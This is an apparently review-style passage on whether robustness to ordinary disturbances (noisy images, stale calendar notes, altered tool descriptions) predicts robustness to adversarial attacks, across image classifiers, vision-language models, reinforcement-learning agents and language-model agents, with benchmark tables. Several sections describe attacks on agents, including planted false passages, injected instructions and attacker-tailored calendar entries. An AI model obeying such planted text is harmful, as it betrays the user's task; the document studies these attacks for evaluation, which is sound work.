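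False passages did the most harm when they sounded ordinary. Agents reached a wrong verdict 54.8% of the time when the passages were in the neutral style of a news agency, compared with 42.4% for a scholarly style and 36.9% for rumour. Without any false passages, the error rate was 7.9%. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would therefore work worst on the passages that mislead agents most often.

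The abstract concludes that resistance to one kind of deception often increases vulnerability to the other. The published figures don't support this. For the five newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested, they are:

| Model | Wrong verdicts with half the passages false (%) | Runs that entered a false loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5 | 99.0 |
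| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4 | 71.4 |

The two models that best resisted false passages also entered the fewest loops. Among the five older models, Qwen2.5 did worst on both tests. Five models are too few to establish a link in either direction, but the results show no sign of a trade-off.

The body of the paper claims, more carefully, that the two weaknesses are independent. Zhan and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the features of a run whether one kind of deception would succeed, then tested it on the other kind. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cues that predict a wrong belief are therefore nearly useless for predicting a wasted search. This weakens the case for a single score for all disturbances, and also for a single score for attacks.

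A low rate can again result from a model rarely using its tools. Llama-3 entered a loop in only 5.6% of its runs, but it had used its tools enough to be at risk in 8 of 450, and it entered the loop in seven of those eight.

### Who selects the disturbance

Two messages with the same text, sent through the same channel, can come from different processes. Old calendar notes turn up at a rate that doesn't depend on how the agent reacts to them, but a fraudster whose first note fails can write another and keep whichever wording works. Researchers who want to separate noise from attacks can therefore define them by how the disturbance was selected.

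Let $f$ be the agent under test, $z$ a disturbance and $\mathcal{R}(f,z)$ the agent's success. Three kinds of test then differ only in where $z$ comes from:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{R}(f,z)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_{\text{ref}}}\big[\mathcal{R}(f,z)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_f}\big[\mathcal{R}(f,z)\big]$$

In a corruption test, $Q$ describes ordinary conditions. AgentNoiseBench uses $Q_{\text{ref}}$, which depends on o3. An attack fitted to the tested agent uses $Q_f$, as fitted attacks on image classifiers do.

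An input can be hostile without being adapted to the agent it is used to test. Zhan and colleagues' fake papers were meant to deceive, but Gemini models wrote them without reference to the agent under test. A result on a fixed set like this therefore has the same limits as a corruption score.

Distinguishing noise from attack by how the input was selected is useful to testers, but an agent at work sees only the message. It can't check whether a false baggage note was an accident or an attack, so its developers have to prepare it for both. Some of the remedies are the same, but not all. It makes sense for an agent to retry a failed call, but it should ignore a planted instruction and continue with the user's task.

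A test report could state the selection in a few entries:

| Test | Source of the disturbance | Chosen to cause failure? | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-GARA | Common interruptions on phones | No | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues' pop-ups | Researchers' design, using the user's request | Yes | The task, but not the agent |
| AgentNoiseBench | Types from logs, text from a tuned generator | Yes | o3 |

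The report would also need the clean score, the solvability check, the number of attempts per task and a measure of how much the attempts differed. For GPT-5.2 on AgentNoiseBench, the entry might read: "The tool noise was of types found in usage logs, and its wording was tuned against o3 and then frozen. GPT-5.2 ran four times per task on a quarter of τ²-bench. Its success rate was 0.81 on clean runs and 0.61 with noise. No attack was fitted to GPT-5.2." A reader could use this to compare GPT-5.2 with other models under the same noise, and would know that an attacker who studied GPT-5.2 itself might push its success rate well below 0.61.

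## Whether gains against one kind of perturbation carry over to the other

If protecting a system against attacks also protected it against ordinary disturbances, or the reverse, one kind of test could partly replace the other. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers usually start with adversarial training, in which a program computes an attack on each training image and the network learns to label the attacked image correctly. They then test the network on corrupted images. Some have also trained networks on corrupted images and tested them against attacks.

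### A broken defence that steadied predictions

An early sign that gains carry over came from adversarial logit pairing, the defence that other researchers soon bypassed. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 that its developers had fine-tuned with this method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images. Under mild ordinary changes to the image, the model's predicted label flipped 41% less often than before fine-tuning, and its five most likely labels reshuffled 40% less. The gains covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

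Logit pairing trains a network to produce similar outputs for a clean image and an attacked copy of it. That is close to what the flip probability measures, so the result is good evidence that stability on attacked images carries over to other slightly altered images, but weaker evidence about accuracy on images with heavy fog.

### Gains on noise and losses in fog

Ford and colleagues measured accuracy directly on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. They compared an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained on images with Gaussian noise. They averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions other than Gaussian noise.

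| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Training on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted glass | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

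Both kinds of training raised the average by almost 5 points, which Ford and colleagues count as support for a shared weakness. But the adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one on only eight of the 15 corruptions. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 55.3% under the contrast corruption and 44.2% in fog, compared with 85.7% and 76.6% for the ordinary network.

The adversarially trained MNIST network did worse than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise, and its results on other corruptions were mixed. Under pepper noise, which damages scattered pixels, it scored 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. It did slightly better than the ordinary network on randomly warped digits, scoring 93.2% against 89.5%.

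Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent. They trained small residual networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and tested them on ten common perturbations. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy under a perturbation by its accuracy on clean images. A network trained without attacks averaged 0.85, and four others, each trained on a different attack, averaged 0.84 or 0.85.

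These averages match because gains and losses cancel. In the network trained on projected gradient descent attacks, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 for noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 for blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 for brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 for shifted images. This pattern is too regular to come from two independent properties, and it resembles the one in the table above.

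The choice of corruptions determines whether the average changes. Laugros and colleagues kept one type of noise and one type of blur, because they found that training on one noise or blur protected against the others. ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs. Counting noise three times and blur four times in their figures changes the tied averages to 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the adversarially trained one. The two papers therefore disagree more about which corruptions to count than about what adversarial training does.

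### Which spatial frequencies a network relies on

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for a property that separates the corruptions on which performance improves from those on which it gets worse. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different widths. Low frequencies are broad changes in light and colour, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph. Fog and lowered contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

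Their hypothesis is that both adversarial training and noise training teach a network to ignore fine detail and lean on the broad patterns. To test it, they measured how much of each corruption's change consists of fine detail:

$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

Here $c(x)-x$ is the change that the corruption makes to the image, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The two kinds of training tended to help more when high frequencies made up a larger share of this change.

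Yin and colleagues also added waves of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the lowest ones. When the images instead had random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

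In the most convincing experiment, Yin and colleagues used no attacks or noise in training, but trained a network behind a filter that removes fine detail from every image. Its accuracy on frosted-glass images was 87.7%, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary network, but it was less accurate than the ordinary network in fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and under the contrast corruption (69.2% versus 82.3%). Relying on low frequencies is therefore enough to produce the same trade-off.

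The explanation is less useful for finding a remedy. Training on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, though it should have helped if only the frequencies mattered. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, because they contain most of the photograph.

Attacks on the ordinary network contained more fine, high-frequency detail than photographs do, while attacks on the adversarially trained network had shifted towards low frequencies. This helps explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence. It strips out fine detail, but an attacker can find errors among the frequencies that remain.

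Their results also show that whether adversarial training appears to help against common corruptions can depend on the score. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but the mCE worsened from 100 to 108, with the ordinary network as the baseline. The mCE rose because each Corruption Error is divided by the baseline's error rate, which gives more weight to losses where that rate is small. On brightened images, the error rate was 5.1% for the ordinary network and 13.0% for the adversarially trained one, a Corruption Error of 255. In fog, the Corruption Error was 273. On shot noise, the error rate fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, but this larger change in error rate only lowered the Corruption Error to 53.

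Part of the loss was already present on clean images, where the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 96.3% for the ordinary one. Brightening the images lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only a fraction of a point more. Fog lowered it by 14.6 points, compared with only 6.3 for the ordinary network.

### How strong the attacks in training should be

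Many of the networks in these comparisons were trained against attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) varied this budget and found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images at 1/255 but not at 8/255. An 18-layer residual network scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training, 73.8% with a budget of 8/255, and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. Compared with ordinary training, the 1/255 budget lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

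Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to clean accuracy, which falls as the budget grows and eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. The network that best withstands attacks is therefore a poor choice for someone worried about corruptions. The researchers tuned the budget on the test corruptions, which would normally exaggerate the gain, but they report that tuning on the separate validation corruptions led to the same results.

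Adversarial training helps against common corruptions even though they change an image about ten times as much as the attacks do, partly because it avoids a weakness of training on Gaussian noise. In an image with thousands of pixel values, Gaussian noise of a fixed strength almost always has the same length, so training only on noisy images covers a thin shell around each photograph and nothing inside it. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained this way did worse on noise weaker than it was trained on, as well as on stronger noise. Adversarial training covers every change up to its size limit. Leaving half of the training images clean also fixes the problem. It raised the accuracy of noise training on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, slightly above the best result for adversarial training with a plain limit on size (83.4%). That comparison favours noise training, since Gaussian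 noise is one of the test corruptions.

The benefit of small perturbation budgets almost disappeared on larger photographs. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to 48.4% at best. Even on CIFAR-10, every method in this comparison lowered accuracy under fog and contrast corruptions.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested published networks on the full ImageNet-C and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152. They conclude that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to corruptions. But the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.2% to 60.5%, so the share of its clean accuracy lost on corrupted images rose only from 48% to 52%. Most of its ten-point drop on ImageNet-C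 came from becoming worse at recognising photographs in general.

Rusak and colleagues then tried a more restricted adversary, a second network that learns which distribution of random noise fools the classifier most but cannot fit the noise to a particular image. When the noise could be correlated across neighbouring pixels, training a ResNet-50 against this adversary raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.4% and left its clean accuracy at 76.1%. Together with the results for small budgets, this suggests that adversarial training helps with corruptions when the adversary is weak enough for the network to keep its clean accuracy.

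### From corruptions to attacks

Training on common corruptions improves robustness to adversarial perturbations much less than the reverse. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten of the common corruptions in their study, and its average score on them rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Under a one-step attack with full knowledge of the network, it kept 2% of its clean accuracy, the same as a network without this training. A network trained on that attack kept 62%.

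The attacks shifted pixels by up to 13 brightness steps, which was strong enough that a small improvement might not show in scores so close to zero. Laugros and colleagues also used weaker attacks, computed on a different network. Under the one-step version, the ordinary network kept 68% of its accuracy and the one trained on perturbations kept 67%, so the training brought no improvement even against a weaker attack.

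Rusak and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improved robustness to attacks that shift each pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness step. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 28.1% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary one and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. This fits the half-space model, in which the nearest error moves away only slowly as accuracy under noise improves. The gain is far too small to matter against an attacker with the usual budget, which allows shifts about 30 times larger.

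A good corruption score therefore can't replace an adversarial test. An adversarial test is somewhat more informative about corruptions, but mainly about noise and some kinds of blur. A tester who relied on it would miss the loss of accuracy in fog.

### Large vision and vision-language models

Larger models are more robust to many kinds of perturbations fixed in advance. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models on six groups of altered images, including ImageNet-C corruptions and objects in unusual artistic styles, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. A tenfold increase in model size lowered this rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3. Although the title refers to adversarial robustness, none of the six groups contains attacks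 fitted to the tested model, so the study can't show whether the same models also resist attacks that search for their weaknesses.

In one of their smaller experiments, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with geometric masks. This made the networks more robust to masks of other shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

For models that combine images and text, the evidence resembles the ImageNet results. Many larger systems use CLIP to process images, and "robust CLIP" is a version trained further to resist adversarial attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared the two on natural variation in images, across classification, segmentation and visual question answering, and robust CLIP did worse in most cases.

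The cause may again be lost clean accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial training after CLIP's main training greatly reduces accuracy on undisturbed images. The paper instead uses attacked images from the start of training, which preserved CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. If lost clean accuracy explains most of the harm, a model trained this way should lose much less accuracy on natural variation than robust CLIP does.

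*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the starting point in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Adversarial training made a standard LLaVA worse on both clean and attacked images. It helped only when the part of the model that processes images had already gone through large-scale adversarial training.

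They also tried a defence that applied strong random transformations to each image before it reached the model. This raised a standard model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, so ordinary disturbances can evidently disrupt small attacks. However, the attacker knew the model but not the transformations, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attack designed to overcome it.

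### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

An agent that learns a video game by trial and error also has to interpret images, and an attacker can alter what it sees without touching the game. Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, developed a form of adversarial training for this case. Let $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ be the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions when it sees $s$, and let $B(s)$ be the set of slightly altered versions of $s$. One version of the method adds this penalty to the training loss:

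$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The penalty is large if some small change to the screen would make the agent act very differently. Like logit pairing, the penalty only encourages consistent decisions, so the agent has to learn which decisions are good from the game's reward.

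Ezgi Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether adversarially trained agents also withstand natural changes to the scene in Atari games, such as different brightness and contrast, blur, or a rotated view. They coped worse than agents with ordinary training. This parallels the losses on contrast and brightness in classifiers. A change in contrast affects the whole screen and can lie far outside $B(s)$, where the penalty gives no protection.

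### A paired test for language-model agents

The agent benchmarks described so far can't show whether gains carry over in language models. AgentHijack and D-GARA measure the effect of ordinary disturbances and AgentDojo measures the effect of attacks, but they use different models, tasks and scaffolds. Zhan and colleagues tested two weaknesses in the same models, but both involved deliberate deception.

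A direct test would run perhaps 20 models in one scaffold on the same tasks, with three versions of each task. The first version is undisturbed, and the second contains an ordinary disturbance, such as an old note in a calendar. In the third, an attacker writes the text of that same calendar entry and has a fixed number of attempts to tailor it to the model being tested. The tester checks that every version is solvable and runs each several times. This gives each model a clean score, a success rate under corruption, and a success rate under attack, where success means completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

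A simple correlation between the last two scores would be misleading, because a more capable model may do better on both. Let $r_{ca}$ be the correlation between the corruption and attack scores, and $r_{c0}$ and $r_{a0}$ their correlations with the clean score. The correlation that remains after allowing for the clean score is

$$\frac{r_{ca} - r_{c0}\,r_{a0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{c0}^2)(1-r_{a0}^2)}}$$

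If the corruption and adversarial scores each correlate at 0.8 with the clean score and at 0.7 with each other, their partial correlation, controlling for the clean score, is only 0.17. The apparent link between them would come almost entirely from general ability.

A correlation above about 0.7 after accounting for ability would support the view that both tests reveal the same weakness, since each score would then explain about half or more of the remaining variation in the other. A value near zero would favour separate tests. If noise and attack are inseparable for agents, the correlation should be high when both arrive through the same channel, such as the calendar, and lower when the disturbance is a failed network call and the attack is an email. With only 20 models, chance alone could produce values of up to about 0.45 in either direction, so only a strong link would stand out.

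Training experiments would need fewer models. Researchers could train three copies of one model with public weights on the same tasks, one with ordinary disturbances, one with attacks and one with neither, and then give all three both tests on new tasks. The third copy would separate the effect of practice on the tasks from the effect of the disturbances, which AgentHijack's comparison did not do. Researchers should report results for each type of disturbance separately. An agent trained against planted instructions might ignore more of them but also start to ignore genuine warnings, and an average could hide that loss as it hid the loss in fog.

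## Whether scores on a corruption suite predict failures elsewhere

People choosing a model mostly want to know how often it will fail with their own cameras, documents or software. A score on a corruption suite such as ImageNet-C, which has fifteen corruptions, helps them predict those failures only if models that do well on the suite also do well under conditions it leaves out. Researchers have checked this for image classifiers by comparing scores on synthetic corruptions with scores on unmodified photographs. The studies of agents below compare one benchmark with another, which is a weaker test.

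### What a corruption score adds to clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. One of their natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that a second team collected using the original ImageNet procedure. Classifiers do worse on these photographs, but for the 78 with standard training, clean accuracy explains almost all the variation in their accuracy there. Any score that rises with clean accuracy will therefore seem to predict results on ImageNetV2, whether or not it measures robustness.

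To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ to the standard classifiers. It gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted test from a classifier's accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Suppose standard classifiers with 76% clean accuracy typically reach 64% on the new photographs. A classifier with the same clean accuracy that reaches 66% would have an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

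Among classifiers with special training methods or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For small adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. The correlations may be low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little. Among the more accurate classifiers, the best scored only about 2 points higher on ImageNetV2 than their standard accuracy would predict, and chance matters more in such a narrow range.

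Effective robustness can also mislead when reported alone. On a test that scores classifiers on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained classifiers were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their low clean accuracy. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without adversarial training.

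### Real blur, drawings and French shopfronts

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes carries over little, if at all, to natural ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues disputed this with four new test sets of unmodified images. They tried several ways of improving a ResNet-50, including two that alter its training images. AugMix layers simple random edits, and DeepAugment passes each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been randomly scrambled. Both methods do well on ImageNet-C without training on its corruptions.

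| Error rate (%) | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from 200 ImageNet classes | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Drawings, toys and other renditions of the same classes | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Shopfronts in North America | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

Gains on ImageNet-C carried over to renditions and to 1,000 real blurry photographs, where every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped again. They did not carry over to photographs of French shopfronts, which look different from the North American ones in the training pictures. Results on photographs of clothing that varied in viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden mostly followed accuracy on undisturbed pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues call the results on blur and renditions a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but that claim is hard to reconcile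 with their own shopfront results.

The measurements are compatible, so the disagreement is mostly about which natural shifts matter. Taori and colleagues also looked at the renditions and found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix beat their curve by 11.2 points. ImageNetV2 may also be a poor test of robustness, because it may leave a robustness method little lost accuracy to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that correcting for statistical biases in how the set was built shrinks the loss of accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6.

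### Corruptions that resemble the training images

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. Gains carry over to conditions that look like the altered training images and tend to shrink elsewhere. The rule against training on ImageNet-C's corruptions still allows training on very similar alterations. For example, AugMix never applies motion blur, but it can overlay shifted copies of a picture, which looks much the same.

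To measure the resemblance, they computed how far a corruption lies from the closest alteration used in training:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \Big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[f(c)\big] \Big\|$$

Here $f(t)$ is the average change that an alteration $t$ causes in a network's internal description of an image, $A$ is a large sample of training alterations, and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the minimum because one close match can be enough. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, and error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

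Across 512 training schemes for CIFAR-10, a smaller distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. (Brightness was one of the exceptions.)

They then built ImageNet-C̄ from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both suites were about equally hard for a network with ordinary training.

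| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all its advantage on the new suite. On ImageNet-C it had matched AugMix and done much better than AutoAugment, but neither result carried over. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half their gains, so some of the progress was general. Five other models, whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images, showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new suite isn't simply harder.

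Ten corruptions are still a small sample. When Mintun and colleagues left out two of them, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were no better than ordinary training. The researchers recommend treating corruption types as data and holding back dissimilar ones for a final test. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C don't serve this purpose because they are too similar to the other fifteen.

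Li and colleagues suspect that newer models are already familiar with ImageNet-C's corruptions from web pictures, and the impulse-noise experiment is also relevant here. If a network needs only rare examples of a corruption, a small share of blurred or noisy pictures among hundreds of millions could be enough to make it familiar.

### Synthetic weather and real weather

A more direct check compares each synthetic corruption with the condition it imitates. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did this for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the models on clear driving scenes, then tested them both on the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

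| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions together | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to go out and photograph bad weather. For ranking models overall, 0.76 is useful. For a car that has to drive in fog, 0.35 is not, since synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in results on real fog. Synthetic frost did better, though nobody designed it to imitate fog. (The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it was never a likely substitute for night.)

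These are also plain correlations between scores. A model that is better at labelling streets in general will do better on both tests, which could account for much of the 0.76 correlation. Subtracting the expected score, as Taori and colleagues did, would show how much the synthetic corruptions add to a test on clear scenes.

### When the same disturbance persists

A suite can also mislead by being too hard. ImageNet-C tests classifiers as if the corruption in each image were new to them, but a dirty factory lens spoils thousands of pictures in the same way. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) let classifiers adapt to a repeated corruption using unlabeled images.

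Their method changes the mean and variance that batch normalisation uses to rescale signals. These statistics normally come from the training images. Schneider and colleagues mixed in the statistics of $n$ corrupted images:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

They treated the variance the same way. $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics keep. With $N = 16$ and a single corrupted image, the training mean gets 94% of the weight and the image's mean gets 6%. Adapting to one image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, and adapting to the full set of images with the same corruption lowered it to 62.2.

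Adaptation can change which model is better. The network that Rusak and colleagues trained on learned noise had a lower mCE than AugMix without adaptation (63.4 against 65.3), but a higher one with it (53.6 against 51.0). When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions, adaptation barely helped, lowering the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The published ranking, made without adaptation, is therefore right for an app that receives unrelated pictures from many people, but wrong for the factory. Adaptation also did not help models trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images before ImageNet.

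The same statistics can help predict a classifier's errors without labels. The classifier made more mistakes the further the statistics of corrupted images were from those of the training images. When results for the same type of corruption were already available, this distance predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points on average. When results were available only for another corruption in the same group, such as a different kind of blur, predictions were off by 5 to 15 points on average.

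### Ten models on two agent benchmarks

A minimal check for agents is whether losses on one set of tasks predict losses on another. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports losses for ten models on APEX-Agents, which has assignments from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and on Toolathlon, which has long tasks across everyday software. All ten models ran in the same scaffold, Codex CLI.

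Each perturbation alters one of four targets:

- the user's request
- the written procedures for the task
- the context carried over from earlier, such as a previous conversation
- the tool contract, meaning the names, descriptions and arguments of the available tools

The alteration removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or makes something incorrect. These three types and four targets give twelve combinations. Each of 25 tasks per benchmark appears once unaltered and once in every combination, so a model has 25 clean episodes and 300 perturbed ones on each benchmark.

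A language model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each changed only its target, kept the goal and left at least one way to succeed. Where possible, ordinary software also checked the format and ran tests. If an alteration removed something essential, a simulated user supplied it when the agent asked.

In one banking task, the agent had to calculate the value that an acquisition adds, which is $(X - Y) \times Z$, where $X$ is the buyer's valuation multiple, $Y$ the multiple it pays and $Z$ the target's earnings. The right answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The perturbation deleted $X$ from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck, and the agent could have asked for it. The agent neither used the slide deck's figure nor asked, and reported 4.5 × 466, or 2,097 million. Because the task was still solvable,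 this failure is fair evidence about the agent. Other cases rely on a language model's judgment that the task was still solvable.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Loss (%) | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
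| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |

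The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and lost almost half of it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored four points lower on clean tasks, lost very little. On Toolathlon, the two models had nearly equal losses. The rank correlation between losses on the two benchmarks is about 0.05, so a model's loss on one is almost no help in predicting how it ranks on the other.

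General ability predicted robustness slightly better. The three models with the highest scores on an outside capability index, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. With only ten models, though, the overall link between ability and robustness could be due to chance.

### How firm the agent results are

With only 25 pass-or-fail tasks, a clean score of 32% has a standard error of about 9 points. Comparing clean and perturbed versions of the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the loss than that error suggests, but each model ran each clean task only once. Claude Opus 5 passed 8 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. If it had passed 7, its loss of 11.6% would have disappeared. GLM-5.2 passed 4, and its loss was 55.6%. One more success would have made that loss 64%, and one fewer would have made it 41%.

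This noise makes the two benchmarks look less related than they are. Even without it, ten models are too few to measure a correlation well, and the measured 0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7. The table does rule out a correlation strong enough for one benchmark to replace the other. The 41-point fall of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on APEX-Agents is also much too large to come from chance variation in one clean run.

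The choice of tasks also raises doubt. Xu and colleagues count 79 tasks in Toolathlon and used the 25 for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs finished within their computing budget. Tasks that send an agent into long loops when something goes wrong were the most likely to be excluded, so the results may understate the damage from perturbations.

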